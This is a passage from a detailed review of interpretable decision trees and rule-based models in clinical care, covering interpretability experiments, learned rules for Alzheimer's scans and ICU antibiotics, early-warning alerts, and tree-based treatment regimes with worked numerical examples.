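Experiments on lists of if-then rules give more precise figures for what slows readers down. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions. The rules recommended meals or medicines for invented aliens, so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating a measurement had no clear effect.

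Giving a concept its own name did not help, and in the medical version people took 13 seconds longer when they had to look up a named combination of symptoms than when the rule spelled it out. A tree that tests "signs of infection" may therefore be slower to use than one that lists temperature and white cell count, although clinicians, unlike the participants, already know many such terms.

Questions about whether a change would alter the result were again the hardest. In the medical experiment on rule length, participants took about 21 seconds longer to answer these questions about a changed symptom than to work out a recommendation from the rules, and their odds of being correct were about a quarter as high. Clinicians often need to ask, for example, whether the advice would still hold if the temperature fell by half a degree. They could read the answer from a display that shows how close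 the patient is to each threshold.

A tree may not be the best format. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which decision tables did better than trees and written rules, although all the participants were business students who had never used any of the three. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) found that putting each measurement in the same position in every rule cut the average time on one task by about 19 seconds, from more than 40. Accuracy was close to 100% either way. If a rule changes at every time step, fixed positions would also make the changes easier to spot.

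Such a rule needs to stay on the screen. In the user study in *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), people classified cases accurately while they could see a decision tree, but much less accurately from memory. A threshold that a clinician memorised that morning might also no longer apply.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

The main safety argument for a readable rule is that a clinician can spot when it is wrong, but the experiments support this argument less than one might expect.

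In their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants insulin advice that was wrong in a third of the practice cases, and told them after each practice decision whether they had been right. The errors came from bad thresholds. For example, the correct rule lowered the dose when planned exercise exceeded 17 minutes, but the computer's rule lowered it only above 20. People who saw the rules, including the faulty thresholds, followed both right and wrong advice more often than people who got no explanation, and did not make significantly more correct decisions.

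Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four larger experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated the price. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

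In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model's workings best predicted its output, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled to the US average, gave the same result.

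Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The message improved people's estimates, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. There was also no disadvantage in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

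All these experiments tested laypeople, and the apartment model was a weighted sum rather than a tree. Clinicians know what a plausible temperature threshold looks like, but experts can still accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

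Studies that included explanations in clinical settings found small or uncertain benefits. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36 seconds per case without an explanation and 43 seconds with combined text and images. They spent no more time on cases where the explanation was wrong, which suggests that the errors did not prompt them to check.

Explanations can also help when the AI system is right and the clinician is wrong. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* reports 359 diagnoses in which a clinician disagreed with a correct AI system. The clinicians were still wrong in 170 cases after seeing only the system's answer, and in 160 after also seeing an explanation.

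There is especially little evidence from intensive care. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found only three studies of explanations for data in tables, which clinical trees use. All three linked explanations to greater trust, which is not the same as better decisions. Only one came from intensive care, and it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Controlled experiments in which clinicians look for errors in a readable treatment rule are hard to find.

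Small trees may still help clinicians reject wrong advice. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice when the explanation was simpler than the task. A clinician can check in seconds whether a temperature threshold of 39.9 °C makes sense, but deciding whether a patient has an infection is far harder. The benefit should be smaller when a threshold is wrong by half a degree, because judging it takes as much knowledge as the original decision.

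The apartment experiments also suggest how to display a rule. A warning about unusual patients might prevent some errors, but a soft tree cannot generate this warning, so the hospital would need a separate check. Clinicians could also record their own decision before they see the rule.

A readable model may be most useful to people who examine it before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with their odd apartments by inspecting the model and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. A group of clinicians could do the same with a tree by asking which patients would fall on the wrong side of each threshold. This is practical for a single fixed tree, or for the nine small trees that fixed history vectors allow.

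## Learned rules for Alzheimer's scans, ICU antibiotics and ICU risk alerts

Pace and colleagues tested their recurrent tree on three tasks: ordering brain scans in ADNI, prescribing antibiotics in MIMIC-III, and copying a simulated doctor whose rule they had written. They also used the ADNI tree to look for scans that doctors had ordered too late or unnecessarily. The tree can support such judgments only if it predicts ordinary decisions well, and on the scan task it does only modestly better than chance.

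### Three patients in the scan task

At each visit, the ADNI tree uses the dementia rating and the previous scan result to predict whether the patient gets a new MRI. Pace and colleagues follow three typical patients from the dataset of about 1,625. Patient B has the same kind of history as the patient in the opening example.

| Patient | Dementia rating | Hippocampal volume | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
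| A, healthy | Normal at every visit | Average on the first scan | No further scan unless impairment develops |
| B, worsening | Questionable, then severe | Below average at every visit | Scan until the rating is severe |
| C, already diagnosed | Severe from the first visit | Below average | No scan unless the patient unexpectedly recovers |

The rule for Patient A is less certain than it looks. Hüyük and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, describe a typical healthy patient who had an MRI at about half of the visits. A tree that has to pick one action can turn an almost even split into "no scan". Pace and colleagues report uncertainty for Patient A and attribute it to variation in how doctors care for healthy people. For Patient B, the tree predicts the early scans with low confidence, and its confidence rises as the symptoms get worse. Overall, it predicts when to stop scanning with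 more confidence than when to scan.

Pace and colleagues compare this rule with Biasutti and colleagues' published flowchart and conclude that the tree has correctly learned that doctors investigate only until they have confirmed the diagnosis. The flowchart and the tree agree on that point, but the flowchart is for patients with symptoms of mild cognitive impairment, so it can't be used to check the rule for healthy people. The comparison also covers the general strategy rather than individual decisions. A stronger test would apply the flowchart to the same visits and count how often its decisions matched the learned tree's.

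The agreement could also come from the design of the study. According to ADNI's *Protocols, Phases, and Schedules*, each new participant gets a schedule based on their diagnosis at screening. In the second phase, ADNI (2014) scheduled new participants' scans at screening, three months later, around month 6 and then once a year. In the third phase, ADNI (2017) scheduled an MRI at every ongoing clinic visit, but people with Alzheimer's disease came to the clinic for only 24 months, and any later follow-up was by phone.

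Pace and colleagues kept only visits within six months of the previous one, so a scan was probably due at most of the visits in their data. If a visit has no scan, the reason may be a missed appointment or an unusable image rather than a doctor's judgement that a scan was pointless. Under the 2005 protocol, even Patient A would have been due for scans at 6 and 12 months.

Two models of almost the same records link a small hippocampus to different scanning decisions. In Pace and colleagues' tree, a small hippocampus leads to another scan as long as the dementia rating is not severe. Deuschel and colleagues found that a small hippocampus at an earlier visit made a later scan less likely, and they explain that it already points strongly to dementia. Both accounts sound reasonable to a clinician, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a learned rule is right.

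### The antibiotic rule

The antibiotic task covers 4,222 intensive-care patients for up to six time steps each. The tree receives eight measurements (temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and five blood results) and predicts whether the patient gets antibiotics. The learned rule tests temperature and white cell count, which doctors commonly use to recognise an infection.

The thresholds depend on the patient's history. Pace and colleagues report that the temperature threshold changes according to whether earlier time steps suggested an infection. Predicting prescriptions requires some adjustment of this kind. Deuschel and colleagues cite guidance that rarely recommends antibiotic courses shorter than five days, so a patient whose fever has gone by the third day will usually continue treatment. A tree with a fixed threshold of 38 °C would wrongly predict that the doctor stops treatment.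 If the threshold falls after a fever, the tree can predict that treatment continues at 37.2 °C.

But the tree has to infer whether the patient is on antibiotics, because the prescription isn't one of its inputs. The history vector depends on which leaf the patient reached, not on what the clinician then did. In ADNI, the previous scan result at least shows whether there was a scan, but none of the eight measurements in the antibiotic task shows whether the patient had antibiotics the day before. If the tree predicts no antibiotics on the first day and the doctor gives them anyway, the next day's rule starts from the history of an untreated patient.

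This is a serious omission because prescriptions rarely change. Deuschel and colleagues rebuilt the task with one time step per day and grouped 2,938 patients by their treatment over four days. Antibiotics were given throughout to 1,707 patients and never to 384, so for 71% of patients the previous day's prescription always matched the next one. With the same eight measurements plus the previous prescription, their recurrent networks reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the recurrent tree. The missing prescription may explain much of that gap, although other differences between the two versions of the data probably matter too. An ordinary tree could use the previous prescription directly, with a gate that tests "antibiotics yesterday?".

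Deuschel and colleagues also found that hematocrit and hemoglobin have a correlation above 0.95, and dropped hemoglobin from their main analysis. A tree trained on both can use either one with almost the same result. If a hospital retrained its tree and hemoglobin replaced hematocrit at a gate, the change would not mean clinicians had started looking at something else.

### How well the trees predict decisions

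The table compares the recurrent tree with three other models that Pace and colleagues tested. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For example, a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the doctor orders the scan and 0.64 if not.

| Model | ADNI AUROC | ADNI Brier | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC Brier | Simulated AUROC | Simulated Brier |
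|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Recurrent tree | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the simulated task, which serves as a check on the method, the recurrent tree copies the simulated doctor's three-step rule almost perfectly, even though the data include ten measurements the doctor ignores. The tree can therefore find a rule that depends on history, at least when the doctor always follows the rule and the data contain everything the doctor used, but neither condition holds in a hospital.

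On ADNI, an AUROC of 0.62 means that the tree gives a random visit with a scan a higher score than a random visit without one only 62% of the time. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart. A cut-off low enough to catch 80% of the visits with a scan would then also catch about 66% of the visits without one.

The tree matches 78% of decisions, but a rule that always predicted a scan would match about as many, because doctors probably ordered scans at roughly 70% to 80% of visits in ADNI. This estimate comes from the models that scored close to chance in Pace and colleagues' comparison, which had areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.72 and 0.83. A model with no skill has an area equal to the share of visits with a scan. Always forecasting a 75% chance of a scan would give a Brier score of about 0.19, almost the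 same as the tree's 0.18.

The tree's lead over the neural network on ADNI is small compared with the network's standard error of 0.04. Other teams' networks did better, from 0.61 for Hüyük and colleagues to 0.72 for Deuschel and colleagues, whose logistic regression without history also beat the tree. The results for INTERPOLE vary even more. Its developers reported 0.60, but Pace and colleagues got 0.44 when they ran it. That difference is larger than the recurrent tree's lead over any model in the table except INTERPOLE, so the ranking of methods on ADNI is not reliable.

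No team got an AUROC far above 0.7 with these inputs, so most of the difficulty probably comes from the data. Deuschel and colleagues raised theirs from 0.72 to 0.76 by adding the patient's age and sex, which evidently help predict who gets a scan. The recurrent tree does not receive either of these inputs.

On MIMIC, the recurrent tree ranks patients by how likely they are to get antibiotics about as well as Pace and colleagues' neural network does. But the tree's probabilities are further from what doctors did, with a Brier score of 0.19 compared with 0.16 for the network. A hospital should therefore be wary of displaying a figure from the tree such as "85% of clinicians would treat this patient".

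With scores like these, the ADNI tree may describe a broad tendency, such as fewer scans once dementia is severe, but it poorly predicts what a doctor will do at a particular visit.

### Can the tree identify a clinician's error?

Pace and colleagues call a visit anomalous if the tree predicts a scan with 90% certainty but the doctor does not order one. These visits make up 8.4% of ADNI. The researchers suggest that the anomalies may point to flaws in the doctors' decisions, because the tree is confident and its low Brier score shows that its probabilities match how often scans happen. But a constant forecast would have a similar Brier score, so the score is weak evidence that the 90% figure is accurate.

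The tree matches 78% of decisions, which is also lower than its probabilities imply. At 8.4% of all visits, the tree gave a scan a probability of at least 90%, but the patient went without one. If its probabilities were correct, this would happen at no more than a tenth of the visits where it was that confident, so those visits would have to make up at least 84% of the total. The tree would be right at at least 90% of them, or about 76% of all visits, and at half or more of the rest, so it would match at least 84% of decisions. Either the tree is overconfident, or the 8.4% and 78% come from different visits, such as training and test data.

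Even correct probabilities would not show which decisions were errors. If 1,000 visits each have a 95% chance of a scan, about 50 will go without one, and the tree gives no reason to think those 50 decisions were mistakes. The doctors knew far more than the two facts the tree uses about each visit. For example, one patient may have been claustrophobic, and another may have had a scan elsewhere the week before.

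Pace and colleagues also estimate that doctors investigated 6.7% of patients late, meaning that these patients had an anomalous visit followed by a scan, which they treat as a correction. But if about three in four visits include a scan, a scan will follow most visits without one, whatever the reason for the gap. A patient who missed one appointment because of snow and had the scan six months later would count as investigated late.

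They note that 6.7% is close to the 6.5% of patients with apparently belated diagnoses that Hüyük and colleagues found with INTERPOLE. But the two analyses measure different things, since Hüyük and colleagues counted patients whose late scan immediately moved the estimated belief to near-certain deterioration. The methods may also have flagged different people. Each would flag roughly 110 patients, and if the two lists were unrelated, only about seven people would be on both. The size of the overlap would be much better evidence of agreement than the similar totals.

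The analysis of high-risk groups has a related problem. Pace and colleagues found that late scans were more common among patients who were over 75, were female or carried ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This could mean that doctors neglect the people who most need scans, but Deuschel and colleagues found that older patients were less likely to get a scan in general. A tree that does not receive the patient's age predicts as many scans for an 85-year-old as for a 65-year-old with the same results, and flags the difference as an anomaly. Some of the difference may be justified. For example, older people are more likely to be fitted with a pacemaker during the study, which can rule out an MRI.

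Because the tree is trained to imitate doctors, even a far more accurate one would copy their common mistakes and flag the few doctors who avoided them.

The tree could still help choose records for review. Clinicians could read a mixture of flagged and unflagged records without knowing which were which, and judge whether each missing scan was an error. If errors were clearly more common among the flagged visits, the tree would save reviewers time. An easier first test would use the simulated data. A researcher could make the simulated doctor omit some treatments at random, then count how many omissions the tree finds and how many correct decisions it flags.

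### Scans labelled uninformative

Pace and colleagues also use the tree's forecasts to find low-value scans, which are those whose result was similar to the previous one and for which the tree had already forecast little change. They found such scans more often among ill patients than among healthy patients.

A scan that finds no change may still have been worth doing, because it can rule out a serious possibility. Hüyük and colleagues give the example of a patient whose third and final MRIs barely changed the estimated belief about the disease. The patient's dementia ratings suggested impairment, however, so a different scan result could have shifted the belief sharply. Hüyük and colleagues therefore call a scan possibly unnecessary only if no result would have changed the belief much. By this standard, 19% of the MRIs in ADNI may have been unnecessary.

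The tree's forecast only partly solves this problem, because it gives one expected value rather than a range of possible results. Suppose patients like this one have a 70% chance of no change and a 30% chance of a sharp decline. A forecast of the most typical course would be "no change", even though the scan has a good chance of revealing something important.

The categories used for hippocampal volume may also explain why ill patients have more low-value scans. Pace and colleagues count a volume as average if it is within half a standard deviation of the population mean, and otherwise as above or below average. If a patient's hippocampus shrinks from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, both scans count as below average and the result appears unchanged. Someone who is already ill has no lower category to move to, so their scans look uninformative even when they show rapid decline.

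Calling the scans "unnecessary" also assumes that they were done to diagnose the patient. ADNI is a research study, and the protocol in its 2017 manual includes volumetric MRI measures among its outcomes. A scan that adds nothing to one patient's diagnosis can still help measure how the disease progresses.

### From a risk to an alert

Intensive-care trees can also predict an event instead of an action. Researchers label each past time step 1 if the event began within a set period afterwards, such as eight hours, and 0 otherwise, then train a tree on these labels. The risk at each leaf is the share of its training time steps labelled 1.

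In an invented example, a tree for circulatory failure first tests whether mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, is below 70 mmHg. The risk is 2% if pressure is at or above that level. If pressure is lower, the tree then tests whether blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is above 1.7 mmol/L. The risk is 30% if it is and 9% otherwise. The unit sets the alert at a risk of 20%.

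| Time | Arterial pressure | Lactate | Risk in the next 8 hours | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 78 | 1.2 | 2% | No |
| 12:00 | 68 | 1.4 | 9% | No |
| 16:00 | 67 | 1.9 | 30% | Yes |

A nurse can see why the alert started. But the tree has only three possible risk values, so every alert threshold between 9% and 30% produces the same alerts. If the unit finds them too frequent, it can only keep alerts for this whole group or turn them all off. The unit also needs a rule for repeated alerts, because a patient who stays in the 30% leaf would set off a new one at every time step.

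*Boosted ensembles* give much finer risk estimates. Training starts with one small tree and adds others one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. The final risk depends on the sum of the outputs from all the trees, which often number in the hundreds. This sum can take a huge number of values, so a hospital can tune the alert threshold precisely. But nobody can follow hundreds of trees at the bedside, and Pace and colleagues point out that developers also have to build summaries of the patient's history by hand.

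Their example is circEWS, an early-warning system for circulatory failure that Hyland and colleagues published in 2020. Its preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), describes training data from more than 54,000 intensive-care admissions in Berne, Switzerland. The system warns of failure in the next eight hours. A patient is in circulatory failure if lactate is at least 2 mmol/L and either mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg or lower or the patient is receiving drugs to support the circulation. According to the *Chinese experts’ consensus on the application of intensive care big data*, the system could identify at-risk patients more than two hours ahead, and its developers validated it on an independent group of patients.

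This definition of failure includes a treatment decision. If lactate is already high and a doctor starts a vasopressor, the patient counts as being in failure from that moment, even if blood pressure never falls to 65. The model therefore partly learns to predict what doctors will do, as a cloned policy does. A unit that starts vasopressors earlier would record more "failures" among otherwise identical patients.

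The circEWS team measured the share of failures that had an alarm beforehand and the share of alarms with no failure afterwards. These measures are closer to what matters at the bedside than a score for each time step. With hourly predictions, a system has eight chances to warn about a failure eight hours away. If it warns at only one of them, it has detected 12.5% of the time steps but 100% of the events.

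### Readable rules from many trees

A compromise is to train an ensemble and then extract a few readable rules from it. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) did this to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 217 facts from the first 24 hours of 21,023 admissions in MIMIC-III. A single tree explained 21% of the variation in length of stay, while ten readable rules extracted from an ensemble explained 31%. However, the training and test patients came from the same Boston hospital, and the model makes one prediction per admission rather than one at every time step.

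A model needs testing at another hospital before anyone can assume that its thresholds work there. The meta-analysis in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* included only models tested on data from a hospital in a different location that had not contributed to their development. Liu, Fan and Zou, in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, report a readable model that meets this condition. It predicts death among stroke patients in intensive care from nine variables, and they tested it on eICU, a separate database. The model is a logistic regression, which had the best AUROC of the six models they compared, so choosing a readable model did not lower the AUROC. But it too makes a single prediction, 24 hours after admission.

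In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a readable alert that updates continuously. They used heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, recorded every second for 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. From these data, they trained a random forest, a set of decision trees each fitted to a random sample of the data, to predict instability within the next three hours. They then turned each path through the trees into an if-then rule. One rule requires blood pressure to be falling unusually fast while heart rate is rising.

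The team used LASSO, a method that removes weak predictors, to shorten the list of rules. Clinicians then reviewed and scored the remaining rules, and the team retrained the system. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events that the system catches. If both are 50%, F1 is 0.50.

| Stage | Number of rules | F1 in Guangzhou test data |
|---|---|---|
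| Rules from the random forest | 3,198 | 0.48 |
| After LASSO | 389 | 0.52 |
| After clinicians' review and retraining | 180 | 0.56 |

The readable version therefore did better than the forest it came from. The last improvement may be due to the clinicians' judgement, the retraining or the shorter list, since all three changed at once.

The result largely held up in an external test on 4,177 patients in MIMIC-III. The 180 rules had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the random forest at its default threshold and 0.48 at a threshold chosen to maximise F1. The forest's F1 fell to 0.20 when the team chose the threshold by the Youden index, which adds sensitivity and specificity, so the choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between readable rules and a forest. The Youden index does not account for how rare events are, and MIMIC-III had 55 examples without an event for every one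 with an event. At that ratio, a threshold with 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity would produce about 15 false alerts for each correct one.

An F1 of 0.53 still means many missed events, many false alerts or some of both. Adding laboratory results and demographic facts raised the forest's AUROC in MIMIC-III from 0.83 to 0.86, and a boosted ensemble reached 0.89. The forest's AUROC fell to 0.80 without the features that describe trends. These features are hand-made summaries of the patient's history, like those that worked well for ordinary trees that copy clinicians. Recording every second instead of every minute made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.82.

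Each alert is easy to read because the system raises it when a patient meets every condition of any single rule, and the screen can show that rule. To know when the system would not raise an alert, a clinician has to check all 180 rules. False alerts can also add up. If each rule gave a false alert once in 10,000 hourly checks, independently of the others, a patient would have one about every two days. The total would be lower because the rules overlap, since all of them use heart rate and blood pressure. But a clinician who approves each rule separately cannot tell how often the whole set will raise an alert.

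Some of the team work for Mindray, which makes patient monitors, so an independent test would be especially useful. Boosted systems have had more demanding tests. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a boosted early-warning score that was developed at several centres and validated prospectively. Externally validated intensive-care alerts that use one small tree are hard to find.

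## Trees that recommend treatment instead of copying it

An alert warns that a patient may get worse but does not recommend a treatment, and a cloned tree only predicts what clinicians usually do. To recommend a better treatment than the usual one, a method also needs a basis for preferring one treatment to another. Researchers have produced readable recommendations in four main ways.

| Route | What it needs | What the reader gets |
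|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Recorded treatments, and optionally outcomes | One tree, with a common treatment in each leaf |
| One tree per stage | Treatments and outcomes at a few shared decision points | A short series of trees |
| Advise only where clinicians disagree | Treatments and outcomes for many similar patients | A list of patient groups with a treatment for each |
| Fit a tree to a decision process | A simulator, or the probability of every change in the patient's state | One tree for the whole process |

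### Following the majority

The 2025 work by Matsson and colleagues, which used separate trees for switching and choosing treatments, also turns a model of clinicians' behaviour into a recommendation. Each leaf groups patients whom clinicians tend to treat alike, and the simplest policy gives everyone in the leaf the most common treatment. A more general version keeps the k most common treatments:

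π(a | s) = p(a | s) / Z if a is among the k most common treatments in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here p(a | s) is the estimated probability that clinicians choose treatment a, and Z is the sum of these probabilities over the k treatments. Suppose clinicians chose drug A for 50% of the patients in a leaf, drug B for 30% and drug C for 20%. With k = 1, everyone gets A. With k = 2, the policy assigns a probability of 62.5% to A and 37.5% to B, and the clinician picks between them. With k = 3, the policy is the same as current practice.

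A majority rule can do better than the clinicians it copies if the less common choices are mostly mistakes or local habits. It does worse if clinicians made those choices for good reasons that are missing from the records, such as an allergy to drug A.

The outcome-guided version also uses results. Among the k most common treatments, it picks

the treatment a with the highest O(s, a)

where O(s, a) is the average outcome of patients in the same leaf who received a. This is where hidden confounding does the most damage. Suppose a leaf holds 200 patients with sepsis whose recorded measurements are alike. Half of them have mottled skin, which nobody recorded, and doctors give those patients vasopressors more often.

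| | Survived with vasopressors | Survived without |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Normal skin | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Whole leaf | 84 of 120 (70%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |

The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, but the data contain only the bottom row, so the outcome-guided policy withholds it. Under current practice, 71% of the patients in the leaf survive. Judging by the records, withholding the drug from everyone would raise survival to 72.5%, but it would actually lower it to 65%. The hidden sign both leads to the wrong treatment and makes that choice look like an improvement. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge this upward bias.

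The most-common-treatment policy gives everyone in this leaf the drug, and 75% would survive, although the estimate from the records is only 70%. Hidden confounding can distort this estimate of the policy's value, but it cannot change the policy's recommendation, which depends only on how often clinicians chose each treatment.

Small leaves also make the estimates too optimistic. If three treatments all have a true survival rate of 80% and each has 20 patients in the leaf, the highest of the three observed rates will typically be about 87%.

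Using separate switch and treatment trees complicates the comparison further. The average outcome for staying on a drug comes from patients in one leaf of the switch tree who stayed on it, while the averages for other drugs come from patients in one leaf of the treatment tree who changed. Patients tend to stay on a drug because it is working, so the comparison probably favours staying unless the recorded measurements fully capture how well the drug is working.

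Matsson and colleagues tested the policies on 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. The arthritis reward was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, and the sepsis reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table shows estimates averaged over 50 random splits of the data, and higher is better.

| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
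|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 71.6 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 74.1 |
| Best average outcome among the two most common | 1.2 | 80.7 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 85.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 97.9 |

The most common treatment would lower arthritis activity by an estimated 1.8 points per stage. In sepsis, its lead of 2.5 points corresponds to about 1.3 percentage points of survival. The middle half of the sepsis estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the value for current practice. In the last row, random doses save nearly every patient with sepsis, which is implausible and casts doubt on all the larger gains.

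### One tree for each stage of treatment

Many long-term illnesses involve only a few big treatment decisions, such as which drug to start and what to do if it fails. A dynamic treatment regime has one rule for each decision. Wang and Tom define the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if the whole population followed it.

Methods for finding this regime usually start with the last decision and work backwards, because the value of an early treatment depends on the treatments that follow. Suppose 80% of patients recover if they take drug A and then the right second drug, but only 40% recover if they take A and then the wrong one. If they start with drug B, 60% recover whatever follows. If doctors chose the wrong second drug for three-quarters of the patients who started on A, only 50% of that group recovered, so B looks like the better first drug. But a regime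 that always chooses the right second drug should start with A, because 80% of patients would then recover, compared with 60% on B.

*Q-learning* fits a regression at each stage to predict the outcome of each treatment, assuming the best choices are made afterwards. Wang and Tom explain that simple regressions are often inadequate for this. Even if a straight-line model is correct at the last stage, the best final treatment changes abruptly at some threshold, so a straight line will fit the previous stage poorly.

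Tao, Wang and Almirall (2018), in *Tree-based reinforcement learning for estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, grow a decision tree at each stage instead:

1. At the last stage, estimate how each patient would have fared under each treatment.
2. Grow a tree that assigns treatments so that the average estimated outcome is as high as possible.
3. Estimate how each patient would have fared if the last treatment had been the one that the tree recommends.
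4. Use these new outcomes to grow the tree for the stage before, and continue back to the first stage.

The estimates in step 1 use *augmented inverse probability weighting*. For one patient and one treatment, the estimate is

m + (y − m)/p if the patient received the treatment, and m otherwise

where m is the outcome that a regression model predicts under the treatment, y is the patient's actual outcome, and p is the estimated probability that a patient like this one receives the treatment. Suppose four similar patients each have a predicted outcome of 60 and a 25% chance of getting a drug. One gets it and has an outcome of 80. That patient's estimate is 60 + 20/0.25 = 140, and the other three keep an estimate of 60. The average is 80, so the one treated patient in effect stands in for all four.

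This estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it gives the right average if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct. It does not correct for a confounder missing from both.

The test at each gate also differs from the one in an ordinary tree. CART looks for groups in which clinicians acted alike, whereas this method looks for groups that do best on different treatments. For each possible split, the program tries every pair of treatments, one for each side, and records the highest average outcome. In this invented example, half of the patients have high lactate:

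| | Estimated survival if all get the drug | Estimated survival if none do |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 70% | 68% |
| High lactate | 60% | 46% |
| Normal lactate | 80% | 90% |

Giving everyone the best single treatment yields 70% survival. Splitting on lactate and treating only the patients with high levels raises survival to 75%. Splitting on age might separate patients with 84% survival from patients with 54%, but it would gain nothing if the drug were slightly better for both groups. In that case, a treatment tree should ignore age, even though a risk tree would probably test it first.

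Tao and colleagues used the method to find treatment regimes for adolescents with substance use disorders. *Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* applied it to records of traumatic finger amputations. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) extends the method's splitting measure to include patients' preferences. *Optimal Policy Trees* (Amram, Dunn and Zhuo, 2022) uses similar outcome estimates but searches for the best tree as a whole, instead of fixing one split at a time as CART does.

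### When some outcomes are still unknown

When the outcome is survival time, records are often incomplete. A patient who was alive when the study ended after two years lived for at least two years, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call such an outcome *censored*. Dropping these patients would remove many of the longest survivors.

Paul and Greiner (2025), in *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes*, adapt Tao and colleagues' method to this problem. For a patient who received the treatment and whose survival time T is known, the estimate becomes

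T/(p · c) + (1 − 1/p) · m

where c is the estimated probability that a patient like this one would still be under observation at time T. If half of such patients would have left the study by then, c is 0.5 and the patient's survival time counts double, to make up for a similar patient whose death went unobserved. The prediction m comes from a random survival forest, a set of trees designed for censored data.

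Paul and Greiner describe the estimator as doubly robust, but that property covers only the treatment and outcome models. If c is wrong, nothing else in the formula corrects the error. This matters in hospital data, where the sickest patients may be the most likely to transfer elsewhere.

To move back a stage, the method adjusts each known survival time for the quality of the later treatment. Suppose a patient survived 30 months after a second treatment. Predicted survival was 28 months with that treatment and 34 months with the best option. The first-stage tree then uses 30 + (34 − 28) = 36 months. For a censored patient, it uses the predicted 34 months.

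Paul and Greiner first tested the method on partly simulated data. They took real measurements from 65,486 hospital admissions of people with coronary artery disease in MIMIC-IV, then simulated two treatment decisions, survival times, and censoring, which affected about 62% of patients. Because they wrote the simulation's rules, they could check each recommendation against the best treatment. They compared their method with ASCL, a recent method for censored data that uses support vector machines instead of trees. The table shows the share of correct decisions across both stages.

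| Treatment options | Distribution of censoring times | Paul and Greiner | ASCL | Same reference treatment for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exponential | 89% | 52% | 66% |
| 2 | Uniform | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | Exponential | 80% | 21% | 62% |
| 3 | Uniform | 69% | 0% | 62% |

The new method does best in every row, but the comparison favors it. With two treatment options, the correct first treatment depended on whether creatinine was above 1.5 and hemoglobin was 12 or lower, which is the kind of rule a small tree can express. ASCL was also a weak competitor here, since it did worse than a fixed treatment in three of the four rows.

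The second test used real outcomes from SANAD, a trial of epilepsy drugs that randomly assigned patients to carbamazepine or lamotrigine, but clinicians chose the doses. Paul and Greiner studied the first two visits of 574 patients, at which a clinician could lower, keep or raise the dose. The outcome was the time until the patient stopped the drug because of side effects or poor seizure control, and only about a third of patients had stopped by the end.

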